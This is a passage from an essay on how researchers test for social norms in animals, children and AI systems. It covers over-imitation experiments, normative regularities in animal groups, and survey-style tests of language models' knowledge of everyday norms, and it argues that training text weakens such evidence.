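Teaching could matter in another way if norms are normative regularities in Westra and Andrews's sense. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teaching that nudges individuals to conform can help maintain a pattern. Animal teaching could then help show that a group has a norm, whatever its members think, but only if the teaching helps keep the pattern going. Meerkats would presumably still be careful with scorpions without any encouragement, because scorpions sting.

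Failing to find teaching in a group is weak evidence that the group has no norms. Hoppitt and colleagues note that researchers had seen surprisingly little teaching among present-day hunter-gatherers. Weavers in Iranian tribal groups pass on their rug patterns in near silence, mostly by letting learners watch.

### Rules that children invent and pass on

Most experiments on children's norms use rules that an adult has introduced. Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello (2014), in *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, studied whether children would make their own rules and impose them on others. They tested 54 five-year-olds in Germany with a four-metre marble run that took three children to operate. One child turned a switch to release the marbles, one put a hand into the tube to bridge a gap, and one diverted the marbles into a red bucket. Each child won a small reward if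 the group collected at least 10 of the 20 marbles. An adult told them the goal, pretended not to know how the apparatus worked, and left the room.

Six groups of three children played seven rounds a day for two days. On the third day, the researchers put each of these 18 children in a new group with two newcomers.

The researchers classified 9,614 remarks about the game. Only 734 were normative, meaning that they contained words such as "must" or "right" or phrases such as "that's how it goes". Normative remarks were most common on the third day, especially in the first round, and the experienced children made more of them than the newcomers. General statements, such as "one must do it like this", were rare until the experienced children met the newcomers. Göckeritz and colleagues conclude that the children saw their own ways of playing as binding on anyone who joined in. The children could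 truthfully have said instead that they had played like this yesterday, but that would have put less pressure on the newcomers.

This conclusion depends heavily on what the children meant by "must". A child who says that the marbles must go into the red bucket may mean only that the group won't win otherwise. Newcomers also need more explanation than experienced teammates do, so we would expect children to make general statements more often when newcomers arrive, whatever the children think about rules.

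A rule that one group of boys invented is harder to explain in this way. Marbles sometimes missed the bucket or bounced out of it. In the first round, the boys picked them up and the experimenter counted them towards the reward. In the fourth round, one boy objected when a teammate collected a stray marble, and said they would play it again. The others went along, and from then on they sent every stray marble back to the start, although they risked losing it on the second run. On the third day, all three boys taught the rule to their newcomers in normative language.

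Here the teacher does correct a learner who has succeeded. The boys had seen that the stray marble would have counted, so their insistence on replaying it can't be advice on how to win. Brandl and colleagues worry that an apparent protest may really be a lesson, but that matters less here because the lesson itself is about a rule with no practical point.

The researchers describe this as anecdotal, and it comes from only one of the six groups. The boys may have borrowed the idea from other games in which an out-of-bounds ball doesn't count, though they would still have been applying a rule.

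A failed proposal in another group suggests that agreement mattered to the children. A girl wanted everyone to wait until the bucket held four marbles before emptying it. Her teammates refused, and she didn't teach the rule to her newcomers on the third day. If she had seen the rule only as her own preference, the newcomers would have given her a second chance to get her way.

### Children who copy useless steps

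Children also learn pointless actions from people who are not trying to impose a rule. In psychology, over-imitation means copying parts of a demonstrated action that plainly do nothing towards its goal.

*'Over-imitation'*, a review by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, describes an influential 2005 experiment in which Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten compared children with chimpanzees. A demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole in the top of a box, then used it in a lower hole to get a reward. When the box was opaque, the first step might have been necessary, but when it was transparent, anyone could see that the stick only hit a barrier. With the transparent box, the chimpanzees tended to leave out the useless step, while the children kept copying it.

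Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), who introduced the term, thought that children do this because they form mistaken causal beliefs. When a child sees an adult deliberately do something to an unfamiliar object, the child automatically treats every step as part of how the object works. This usually helps children learn about devices with hidden mechanisms, but it misleads them when a step is useless. Lyons and colleagues found that children kept copying unnecessary steps under time pressure, and even after direct warnings about them.

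Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) argued instead that children are learning a norm. Children may think people are supposed to perform the useless step, without knowing what it is for. When the researchers asked five-year-olds what they had to do to reach the goal, most did not mention the useless step, although most did mention a comparable step that was necessary. This counts against the idea that the children had just misunderstood the box. According to Göckeritz and colleagues, Kenward (2012) also found that preschoolers insist that somebody else perform the useless step, and justify this in normative language. A child who was only mistaken about the box might give advice, but would have less reason to speak as if there were a rule.

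Changes in copying with age also suggest that causal mistakes don't fully explain it. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois (2025) found little over-imitation at 16 to 21 months. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* reports that faithful copying appears between 18 months and three years and increases through childhood into adulthood. Adults presumably understand boxes better than toddlers do, so they should copy less if causal mistakes were the main cause. But older people can also remember longer sequences and may try harder to please an experimenter, so the increase is not specific evidence of norm learning.

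### When children stop copying

Both explanations predict a high rate of copying, and so does a third, that children copy to get on with the demonstrator. A high rate therefore doesn't favour any of them. Studying when children stop copying is more informative.

Keupp and colleagues (2016) tested whether preschoolers would copy a useless step when it destroyed a valuable object that belonged to the experimenter. The children copied the step less than when it did no damage.

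A child who believed the step was necessary would have to accept the damage or give up the goal, so a child who skips the step and still pursues the goal evidently doesn't think it is necessary. The result also counts against the explanation that children copy out of blind compulsion. It is compatible with norm learning, because people set minor norms aside when something more important is at stake. For example, someone who always takes their shoes off indoors will still run in wearing them to put out a fire.

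But the children's reluctance to copy actions that would break the adult's things does not prove that they had learned a norm, since a child who copies to please the adult would also have a good reason not to break them. Other patterns in whom or what people copy are similarly ambiguous. *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver* (Mackie and Huber, 2024) cites findings that people's copying depends on whether the demonstrator belongs to their group, speaks their first language or has just helped someone. People might copy such demonstrators because the demonstrators are good guides to local norms, or just because they like them. Kenward's finding that children insist on someone else performing the useless step is better evidence of a norm, since a child can stay on good terms with the demonstrator without making anyone else perform it.

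The explanations may also apply at different times. Schleihauf and Hoehl, whom Mackie and Huber cite, propose that people first copy automatically, and decide whether to keep copying only once they understand that a step does nothing. On this account, a first trial is poor evidence of norm learning. A better test would ensure that the child understands the box, then vary how much effort the action takes, who demonstrates it and whether it looks like a convention.

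Many experiments discard information that would help to identify a norm. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, point out that a child who taps a box once often gets the same score as one who taps it three or five times, and that many scoring schemes ignore the order of the steps. But a custom can require a specific number of repetitions or depth of bow. Most experiments also use a box with something desirable inside, whereas the steps of a religious ritual rarely have an immediate visible effect. When children ask what to do, experimenters often say something like "do it however you want", which might make a child less inclined to look for a rule.

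### Apes that skip the useless step

Whiten, in *Conformity and over-imitation*, concludes that over-imitation is universal in human cultures but minimal or absent in other animals tested in similar situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two studies as evidence that animals do not over-imitate: Horner and Whiten's study of chimpanzees, and Clay and Tennie's (2018) comparison of children with bonobos, *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?* The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki has taken this absence as a reason to doubt that animals have social norms.

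Allen and Andrews (2024) argue in *How not to find over-imitation in animals* that over-imitation exists to help individuals learn norms, so an animal should be selective about when it copies useless steps, as it is when it learns a skill. In their view, studies that found no over-imitation overlook this selectivity. For example, a chimpanzee might have no reason to adopt the customs of a human, who doesn't belong to its group. After reviewing the positive findings too, they conclude that some primates and canids may be capable of over-imitation.

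This is a reasonable objection to concluding that chimpanzees can't learn arbitrary norms because they ignored this step. However, Marin and colleagues note that experiments with children also typically use unfamiliar adults, and the children copy them anyway. One could reply that, to a child, an unfamiliar adult is still a plausible source of human customs. To settle the matter, researchers would need to predict which demonstrators and actions apes will copy, and then test those predictions.

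### Dogs that copy their owners

Dogs grow up among humans, so a human demonstrator is more natural for them than for apes. In *Exploring the evolutionary origins of overimitation*, Johnston, Holden and Santos (2017) had a person demonstrate a useful action and a useless one on a puzzle, then gave the puzzle to dogs and dingoes. The animals performed the useless action less often as the trials went on, and the researchers reported clear evidence against over-imitation in both species. Ludwig Huber's team in Vienna disputed this in *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* (2018), because most of the dogs had copied the useless action at first.

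Huber's team put two coloured dots on a wall, away from the food, so that dogs would be less likely to think touching the dots released it. About half the dogs copied their owner's useless touching. Only dogs that had seen the whole sequence reproduced it exactly, which is hard to explain by curiosity about the dots. In a later experiment (2020), dogs copied a stranger less than they had copied their owners, which fits the idea that they copy out of affection or a wish to bond.

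If that is right, dogs with a closer relationship to their owner might copy more. Huber, Kubala and Cimarelli (2022), in *Overimitation in Dogs*, tested this and found no significant link overall, though they thought the data hinted at one. Mackie, Trehorel and Huber, in *Watched or not*, list high scores on both closeness and copying among the evidence for a social motive, but a non-significant result can't support that.

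Mackie and Huber's 2024 experiment tested whether dogs copy unnecessary actions because they misunderstand the task. Owners stepped into an open box on all fours, pushed the lid off a bucket with their nose to reveal a ball, and stepped into the box again. Of the 81 dogs, 25 had already tried both actions and could have learned that only the bucket produced a ball. Another 28 had only walked past the objects, and 28 saw no demonstration.

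In each of four trials, the researchers scored the dogs' interest in the box before and after they got the ball. The dogs with experience showed some interest on 77 of 200 occasions, and those without it on 86 of 224, or about 38% for each group. Dogs that saw no demonstration showed interest on 21% of occasions. Experience shifted some of the dogs' interest in the box to after they had the ball, but did not reduce it overall. Mackie and Huber infer that confusion explains part of the early copying and that the later copying has a separate social motive.

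Their data give only modest support for this. A dog was scored as interested if it walked up to the box while looking at it. The owners had demonstrated stepping into the box. Dogs did this with all four paws on 9 of 200 occasions in the experienced group, 7 of 224 in the inexperienced group, and 5 of 224 in the group that saw no demonstration.

A dog that never got the ball also automatically scored zero for interest afterwards, and the dogs without a demonstration got the ball less often. The difference between the groups shrinks but doesn't disappear if only trials in which the dog got the ball count. In those trials, the experienced dogs showed later interest in 37%, the inexperienced dogs in 26% and the dogs without a demonstration in 16%. People had also encouraged the experienced dogs to step into the boxes before the test, so these dogs may have been repeating something their owners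 seemed to want.

Research on puppies also shows why dogs that see no demonstration are an important comparison. Vetmeduni Vienna's *Curiosity over imitation* reports that puppies touched the dots about as often before a demonstration as after it. First author Karoline Gerwisch attributes the touching mainly to exploration and suggests that more exact copying may develop only with a stronger bond. The ManyDogs Project's *ManyDogs 2* describes plans to study over-imitation across many laboratories, which should give a more reliable estimate of how often adult dogs over-imitate.

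Even if dogs copy their owners because they want to be like them, that doesn't show that they think a bucket ought to be opened that way. A dog that takes the ball first and visits the box later doesn't seem to regard the box as part of the correct procedure. Mackie and Huber suggest that humans may be more sensitive than dogs to the conventional order of actions.

### Useless steps as lessons

If every newcomer copied a useless step, it could survive for generations even if nobody thought it ought to be done. Over-imitation therefore helps explain how individuals could acquire arbitrary norms, but it is only weak evidence that a particular copier thinks the action ought to be done.

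Teaching is better evidence that an individual wants others to act in a certain way. When the lesson is useful, however, the teacher may only want the learner to succeed, or may be responding to a begging call. The first explanation doesn't apply when the lesson is useless, so the boys who made newcomers replay their marbles are more persuasive evidence than the meerkats, even though the data on meerkats are much better. Kenward's preschoolers provide similar evidence when they insist that someone else perform a useless step. The experiments on apes and dogs measured only whether the animals copied such a step, not whether they minded when another animal left it out.

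## Observing social norms in animal groups

A norm belongs to a group, but when a dog in a laboratory leaves out one of its owner's pointless steps, there is no group of dogs around to react. Westra and colleagues argue that belonging to a group makes norms unlike most things that comparative psychologists study, such as a sense of number, which researchers can measure by testing animals one at a time. They propose first finding out which patterns of behaviour a group's members keep up through the way they treat one another, and only then asking what goes on in the members' minds.

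Their main reason is that theories differ widely on which mental abilities norms require. Andrews's own theory, naive normativity, requires only simple ones, such as telling group members from outsiders. Evidence that would satisfy this theory may not count at all for a supporter of Bicchieri's more demanding one.

Biologists had a similar dispute about animal culture in the 1990s. Potato washing had spread from one young macaque to others in a Japanese troop, but sceptics would not call this culture without evidence of teaching and imitation. Researchers then adopted definitions that an observer could apply. One defines culture as behaviour that animals learn from one another, that lasts, and that differs between groups for reasons other than genes or environment. Researchers have since found cultural practices in species as different as chimpanzees and fruit flies, and they treat how each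 practice spreads as a separate question.

### From a pattern to a norm

Westra and colleagues want observers to look for normative regularities, which they define as socially maintained patterns of behavioural conformity within a community. Members can conform by behaving alike or by each doing what their role requires. A community can be a whole species or a single pair.

The definition depends mostly on social maintenance. Members of a group maintain a pattern if they respond to conformity or deviation in ways that give individuals an incentive to conform. Negative maintenance leaves deviants worse off. It includes third-party punishment and retaliation by victims, but nobody has to intend to enforce the pattern. If animals avoid a deviant just because its behaviour confuses them, that may be enough to make it conform. Positive maintenance rewards conformity, for example with company,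 cooperation or higher status.

The method comes down to three steps:

1. Find a pattern of conformity. Researchers can observe one in the wild or introduce one themselves.
2. Rule out causes that would produce the pattern without any social response. Animals may crowd around a waterhole in the dry season because they all need water and there is nowhere else to drink. They may also just be copying their neighbours.
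3. Look for responses that maintain the pattern. Researchers can watch how others treat those who conform and those who don't, or check whether individuals conform more when others can see them.

Researchers don't always need to rule out a genetic cause. Westra and colleagues allow that a normative regularity can have a large biological component, as human incest taboos do. Ruling one out matters more when researchers claim that a norm distinguishes one community from another, because the communities might differ genetically.

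A behavior can have a practical cause and also be a social norm. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, give the example of a ski hill where most people keep to the marked runs. The runs are groomed and lead to the chairlift, so skiers have good reason to stay on them even if they know of no rule. But the ski patrol may also scold anyone who leaves them, and an observer who stopped looking after finding the practical reason would miss the norm.

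An experiment by Hopper and colleagues (2011) shows how the test with and without onlookers might work. The researchers taught the top-ranking female in a group of chimpanzees to trade one kind of token for a piece of carrot. Most of the other chimpanzees discovered that they could trade a second kind of token for a grape, which they preferred, but they kept trading for carrots as she did. Westra and colleagues suggest also letting such chimpanzees choose in private. If they then switched to grapes, this would be evidence that they had conformed for social reasons.

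If they stuck with carrots in private, however, that would not rule out a norm. Westra and Andrews point out that people sometimes wait for the walk signal when no cars are around and nobody is there to enforce the rule.

A lack of visible sanctions is also hard to interpret. Violations may be rare, and when one does occur, low-ranking bystanders may notice it but be in no position to act. Westra and colleagues suggest measuring signs of arousal, such as wider pupils or a cooler nose. If animals of every rank showed these signs after violations but only the high-ranking ones intervened, the others' inaction would not mean that they had failed to notice.

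### Two reasons to do as the locals do

Animals that move to a new group offer a natural test because they often arrive with different habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of conformity, and a newcomer that adopts a local habit may be showing either one.

In informational conformity, the newcomer treats what others do as a guide to what works, like a tourist who picks the restaurant where the locals eat. In normative conformity, it conforms because others treat conformers and nonconformers differently, like a tourist who dresses up for a restaurant to avoid being stared at. Only normative conformity involves social maintenance. Despite its name, it doesn't require an ought-thought, since the newcomer may have learned only that fitting in makes life easier.

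### Monkeys that changed their food

*Potent Social Learning and Conformity Shape a Wild Primate's Foraging Decisions* (van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten, 2013) tested how strongly wild monkeys follow their neighbours. The researchers gave groups of vervet monkeys in South Africa maize dyed pink and blue. In each group, one colour tasted bitter, so some groups learned to eat only pink maize and others only blue. Months later, the researchers offered both colours without the bitter taste. According to the University of St Andrews' *Case Study 4*, 26 of 27 infants first ate only the colour their mother preferred.

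Ten males then moved to groups that ate the other colour. Scientific American's *Cultural Copying and Learning Observed in Monkey and Whale Species* reports that seven of them chose the local colour the first time they ate any maize there. Nine chose it the first time they fed with no higher-ranking monkey around. The exception was a male who took the top rank in his new group as soon as he arrived.

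The experiment does well on the first step and much of the second. Both colours were available and neither was still bitter, so the food supply doesn't explain why the males switched. Genes don't explain it either, because the experimenters decided which group would prefer which colour, and a male's genes don't change when he moves. One colour tasting better can't explain all the switches, because six males moved from blue groups to pink ones and four moved the other way, according to Scientific American's *Animal culture*.

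But the males may just have been using the residents as a guide to food. Colour had once been a reliable sign of a bitter taste, so a newcomer who saw a whole group eating the colour he had learned to avoid, and leaving the one he liked, had good reason to think that the bitter colour was different here. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* discusses both this kind of explanation and the possibility that males match the residents to be accepted, and concludes that the evidence cannot yet distinguish between them. It mentions further tests where the groups' ranges overlap, because the males would already know these areas and have less need to learn from the residents.

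Later work on vervets gives some support to the informational explanation. *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* describes how two wild groups learned to open peanuts. In the best-fitting statistical model, the monkeys copied the most successful technique and higher-ranking individuals. There was only weak support for a tendency to copy the most common technique.

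The exceptional male is slight evidence the other way. He presumably knew no more about the local food than the other newcomers did, so he had the same reason to follow the residents' example. His rank set him apart, because it gave him less to fear from the residents. But he was only one animal, and he may have been unusual in other ways.

The experiment provides little evidence on the third step. Nobody has shown that residents treated a male worse for eating the wrong colour, or that males who switched quickly were accepted sooner. Andrews and colleagues say that studies of costly conformity in animals generally lack this kind of information. The males were more likely to eat the local colour when no higher-ranking monkey was around, the opposite of what one would expect if they conformed to avoid punishment. This result is hard to interpret because the higher-ranking monkeys were probably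 keeping them away from the food they wanted. A better test would use onlookers who could see the newcomer but not compete with him for food.

### A chimpanzee that crossed her arms

Food is an awkward subject for these tests because animals can learn a lot about food from what others choose. A strange way of walking has less of this problem. Female chimpanzees at Royal Burgers' Zoo in Arnhem have a tradition of walking with their arms crossed, which makes walking less efficient. In *Zoo-housed female chimpanzee adopts local female-specific tradition*, Goldsborough, Webb and colleagues (2021) observed two new females join the group when the tradition was more than 20 years old.

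One of the two females began to walk this way after meeting only one resident female, and did so often over the next six months of observation. The other never did. Two years later, the female who had adopted the walk appeared better integrated into the group.

Neither the zoo's environment nor a shared need seems to explain the walk, since the other newcomer lived in the same place and walked normally. The newcomer who adopted the walk also probably didn't think it was a useful technique. Being better integrated into the group is the kind of reward that could maintain a habit.

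However, there were only two newcomers, so even if the walk had no effect on integration, there would be an even chance that the one who adopted it would be the better integrated. She may also have been more sociable to begin with, which could explain both why she copied a resident and why she made friends. Westra and colleagues say researchers would need to track when each newcomer's behaviour changed and when the residents' treatment of her changed, and to control for other ways of winning acceptance, such as grooming.

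Goldsborough and colleagues' result also doesn't show how the residents responded to the walk itself. The newcomer took it up after meeting a single resident, so acceptance by the wider group is very unlikely to have prompted her to start, though it may have encouraged her to continue. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* cites an experiment in which monkeys were friendlier towards those who copied them. If chimpanzees respond the same way, the residents may have become friendlier towards this female because she imitated them. If that kept her walking with her arms crossed, it would count as positive maintenance, even if no resident thought she ought to walk that way.

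More cases would help, and zoos could provide them because they routinely move animals between groups to prevent inbreeding. The newcomers may not conform, however. *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches* describes the evidence for conformity in animals as mixed and cites a study in which captive chimpanzees that changed groups did not conform.

### Crickets that eat one another

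If social maintenance needs no intention and no idea of a rule, very simple creatures may have normative regularities. Mormon crickets march in swarms of millions, which can be 10 kilometres long and cover two kilometres in a day. According to Westra and Andrews, they march when they have used up the nearby protein and salt and the only remaining source is other crickets. Each cricket chases the one in front and flees the one behind. *The Social Context of Cannibalism in Migratory Bands of the Mormon Cricket* (Bazazi, Ioannou and colleagues, 2010) likewise describes crickets that bite those ahead of them and move when others attack from behind.

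A cricket that stops marching may get eaten by the others, so their responses make it dangerous not to conform. Marching therefore fits the definition, although it seems absurd to say that crickets have a social norm.

Westra and Andrews accept that marching is a normative regularity. They think this conclusion seems absurd mainly because people assume that a norm must involve some representation of a rule, and they want to set that assumption aside. They also argue that some human norms may work similarly. Someone who stands still on an escalator while everyone else is walking gets jostled, and may learn to walk without ever thinking about a rule. Andrews and colleagues add that the definition is deliberately permissive, because researchers who begin with a narrow one may exclude some of the mechanisms behind human norms before studying them.

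This is a reasonable defence of a category that helps researchers decide where to look. But under this category, finding a normative regularity in chimpanzees does not show that they have anything crickets lack, so anyone interested in norms in the usual sense will want to know more.

Westra and colleagues offer two narrower categories that still make no assumptions about psychology. One covers sets of normative regularities that distinguish communities of the same species, as different customs distinguish human societies. The other covers norms about enforcing norms. In many Western societies, for example, parents may punish their child for misbehaving, but a stranger may not. To find such norms in animals, researchers would check whether individuals that fail to enforce a norm are themselves shunned or punished. Westra and Andrews also suggest distinguishing patterns that collapse as soon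 as enforcement stops from patterns that persist.

### Does the approach test anything?

In *Theory-Construction in Comparative Cognition*, Sánchez (2024) argues that work on animal normativity has not produced a proper theory of animal minds. Sánchez criticises Frans de Waal and Andrews, among others, as well as Westra and Andrews's earlier proposal to define norms by behaviour.

Sánchez argues that if "animals have norms" is only a claim about behaviour, it reveals very little about their minds. Bees and taxi drivers can both navigate, but they do it by different means, so we can't infer from the word "navigation" that their minds are alike. Similarly, we can't infer that two species have similar minds just because we say that both have norms.

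If the claim that animals have norms is a claim about their minds, Sánchez thinks the evidence is too weak. The behaviours that advocates cite could also be self-interested, and advocates tend to ignore negative results, such as the finding that chimpanzees did not punish thieves on others' behalf. They also group together behaviours as different as respect for rank and cooperative hunting without explaining what evolutionary problem a single capacity for all of them would have solved. Sánchez also complains that advocates mostly argue that norms do not require particular abilities, which gives other researchers nothing to test.

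The journal accepted Sánchez's article before Westra and colleagues published their 2024 paper. The 2024 paper does not mention the article, but it answers some of the complaints. It lists behaviours to measure and makes predictions that could fail, for instance that animals will conform less when likely enforcers are absent. Westra and colleagues take no position on whether any animal has norms, and they expect different species to maintain norms by different psychological means, so they could agree with Sánchez about the bees and the taxi drivers. The charge of ignoring negative results is unfair at least to Fitzpatrick, whose 2020 paper discusses the food-theft experiment in detail.

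The complaint about evolution is harder to dismiss. Westra and colleagues deliberately leave evolutionary history out of their definition, and they say little about why norms would have evolved in particular species. They could reply that biologists need to know which species have normative regularities before explaining how these evolved. But this is only a plan for research until researchers have found some well-documented cases.

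### Groups of AI agents

Researchers applying this approach to AI would first study what a group of agents does, and then what any one agent thinks. A group could therefore have norms in this sense even if none of its members has an ought-thought.

Suppose AI agents trade in a simulated market and nearly all of them quote prices in round numbers. If they are copies of one model, they might do this even in isolation, much as animals with the same needs all go to the same waterhole. A researcher could check by running each agent alone. The developer may also have told them to use round numbers, in which case the agents need not be maintaining the pattern themselves. But if the agents trade less with anyone who quotes unrounded prices, and unrounded prices become common once the researcher hides who quoted what, that would be good evidence that the agents maintain the pattern socially.

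Such an experiment would avoid some of the problems of the animal studies. Researchers could record every response, and they could introduce the same newcomer hundreds of times instead of comparing two chimpanzees.

The text confound also matters less for a claim about the group. Agents may avoid odd prices, or agents that quote them, because of something in their training text, but if this avoidance leads the others to conform, it still maintains the pattern. The confound matters again if someone treats the avoidance as evidence that an agent thinks the others are doing something wrong.

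## Question-and-answer tests of language models and the problem of training text

To find out what a single AI agent has learned about norms, rather than what norms a group maintains, researchers have to study that agent individually. The easiest way to study a language model is to ask it questions. Unlike an infant or an ape, it will answer, and researchers can repeat a question as often as they like.

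### Predicting how people rate behaviour

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios that combined a behaviour with a setting, such as reading in church or running at a football game. People in the United States had rated how appropriate each one was on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked four models to predict the average rating, repeated each question five times, and averaged the answers.

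GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, missed the average rating by a mean of 0.68 points, and none of the 555 participants came as close with their own ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were off by 0.76 to 0.87 points, and each did better than at least 98% of the participants.

The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting an average while the participants were giving their own opinions. Someone who sees nothing wrong with kissing at the movies may know that other people mind. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this mismatch by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. The six models tested still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme answers even when asked to estimate what others thought.

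The models also tended to make the same mistakes. People rated mumbling at the movies 4.00 on average, while the four models in the 2025 study predicted between 1.04 and 1.92. The models overrated kissing at the movies, predicting 6.11 to 7.53 when people's average was 4.57. Strimling and colleagues suggest that "mumble" usually has a negative meaning, even though mumbling is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema, and that films and books make kissing there seem more acceptable than it is. They call these explanations speculative, but both are consistent with the models having learned about cinemas from text. In the follow-up, averaging several models' estimates helped little because their errors were so similar, while averaging people's estimates helped a lot.

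A model can do very well on this task without having an ought-thought, because the average rating is a fact about how people answered a survey. A good pollster could similarly predict what a religious community thinks of blasphemy without sharing its view. As in interviews with children, the answers show what the model knows about prevailing norms, not whether it treats them as binding. Such knowledge is still part of norm cognition, because nobody can apply a norm without some understanding of what it requires.

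### Norms in 90 societies

People write a great deal about life in the United States, so its norms are probably an easy case for language models. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations. They gave a model the name of a society and asked it to estimate the average rating there. After exploratory work with GPT-5, they preregistered two predictions and tested them on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

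For each of the 150 scenarios, they compared how much the model's estimates varied between societies with how much the survey averages did:

compression = SD(model estimates across societies) / SD(survey averages across societies)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A compression of 1 would mean that the model showed differences between societies as large as those in the survey. The four models averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, so the differences they showed between societies were less than half as large as the survey's.

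The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour. For the average scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey averages was only 0.23 to 0.33. Asking in local languages helped modestly. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second closest.

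The models distinguished societies fairly well on kissing and flirting, but badly on talking and reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, accuracy rose with the share of concerns that were about vulgarity (r = .88). Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences involving vulgarity. If so, a model's accuracy on a norm depends partly on how much people have written about it, though 15 behaviours are too few to be sure.

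The low scores don't prove that the models lack the information, because different prompts might draw out more of it. Newer models may also do better. The researchers tested no models released after March 2026, although they used later ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, to help prepare the paper.

### Predicting what happens to violators

Someone may know that an action is wrong without knowing who is entitled to object. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested models on this with 450 everyday violations drawn from Reddit posts, such as a man wearing his friend's and brother's underwear. They asked 871 people how the violator and onlookers would feel, and what the onlookers would and should do. The onlookers were close friends and family, looser acquaintances such as coworkers, or strangers. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus,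 answered the same questions.

People expected close friends and family to do nothing in 22% of cases, acquaintances in 38%, and strangers in 60%. They expected direct confrontation from these groups in 35%, 12.5%, and 8% of cases, respectively. The models predicted too many sanctions. They did worst with strangers, where their average F1 score for predicting what onlookers would do was 0.48. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses sanctions that people expected or predicts sanctions that they didn't.

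The models also differed from people on gossip. People thought onlookers would gossip but didn't think they should. When the researchers asked the models what onlookers should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip to verbal confrontation, whereas people still preferred restraint.

Rai and colleagues conclude that the models lack the idea that a person's right to sanction depends on their relationship to the violator. This conclusion seems too strong, because the three commercial models and one of the others predicted more inaction by strangers. A model that condemned every violation automatically would not do that. Their predictions seem to reflect the fact that strangers hold back, but to underestimate how much.

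The models also did worse at predicting what people thought onlookers should do than what people thought onlookers would do. For acquaintances, the average F1 was 0.46 for "should" and 0.56 for "would". The researchers infer that models learn regularities better than they learn the expectations behind them. This is possible, but the gap could also arise because people recommended gossip less often than they expected it, and F1 tends to fall as the predicted event gets rarer.

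The human answers aren't a record of real behaviour either. Rai and colleagues note that people often overestimate how much others enforce norms, and people in Milgram's queues often let violations pass. The models' answers may therefore differ even more from real behaviour than from the human answers.

Researchers can also test how a model responds to sanctions. In *SCENE* (2026), models took part in group chats in which scripted characters reacted to breaches of a norm. The models repaired their behaviour in 80.4% of cases after a direct rebuke and in 61.4% after mocking parody. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also adapted to norms that earlier messages had only demonstrated, while four open-weight models did not. Changing behaviour in a chat is closer to norm-governed conduct than answering a survey is, but people often apologise in chats when told off, so a model could have learned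 to do the same from such chats in its training text.

### How much a correct answer is worth

Evidence supports a hypothesis over a rival only if it is more likely under the hypothesis than under the rival. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly it does so, much like the Bayes factors in Kanakogi and colleagues' study of infants:

LR = P(behaviour | norm cognition) / P(behaviour | rival explanation)

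Multiplying the odds one gave the hypothesis beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should have afterwards.

Suppose a child who understands the rule of a game protests at a mistake with a probability of 0.6, because some children are too shy to speak up. A child who merely prefers the game played one way protests with a probability of 0.1. These numbers, and the ones for the model below, are made up for illustration. The ratio for the child is

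0.6 / 0.1 = 6.

If norm cognition and mere preference seemed equally likely at first, the child's protest raises the probability of norm cognition from 50% to about 86%.

Now suppose a language model with norm cognition protests with a probability of 0.95, and one that only imitates human text does so with a probability of 0.9. The ratio is

0.95 / 0.9 ≈ 1.06.

If the odds start even, the model's protest raises the probability of norm cognition only from 50% to about 51%. The model protests more reliably than the child, but its protest is much weaker evidence because of the text confound, which means that the rival explanation predicts the protest almost as well as norm cognition does.

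Even if a model with norm cognition always protested, the ratio would rise only to 1.11. A test that an imitator passed just 30% of the time would be far more useful, with a ratio of about 3.2.

Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. If the passes were independent evidence, twenty of them would multiply to a ratio of about 3, but a model that has learned to imitate one complaint about a broken rule will probably imitate the others too.

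With these numbers, silence would be stronger evidence than protest. Its likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.1, which halves the odds of norm cognition. Silence would be weaker evidence if post-training for politeness had made the model less likely to object.

The control conditions in the protest experiments do not remove the confound. People write complaints when somebody breaks the rules of a game, but not when they are doing something else. A model that imitates what people write should therefore object more when Max says he is joining the game, as the children did.

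### What the training text may contain

Training text could help a model pass a test of norm cognition in at least three ways, and changing the test to prevent one may not prevent the others.

- The content of familiar norms: people have written that one shouldn't push into a queue or talk in a library, so a model may already have the answer before a test begins.
- The script of protest and blame: in stories and arguments, someone breaks a rule, a bystander objects and the offender makes excuses. A model could continue this pattern even if the rule were new to it.
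- The published experiments: papers on children and puppets describe the set-up, the mistake and the children's objections. A model that has read about daxing may know what the participant in such an experiment usually does.

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell distinguishes data contamination, where the test items are in the training text, from what Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, where a model pieces together an answer from similar questions and answers. Removing exact copies of a test from the training text doesn't prevent approximate retrieval.

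The results on norms fit some of these routes better than others. The models in the 90-society study got both the size and the pattern of the differences wrong, so they evidently hadn't just memorised the survey. They did better on kissing and flirting, as one would expect if they had learned the content of norms from what people wrote about them.

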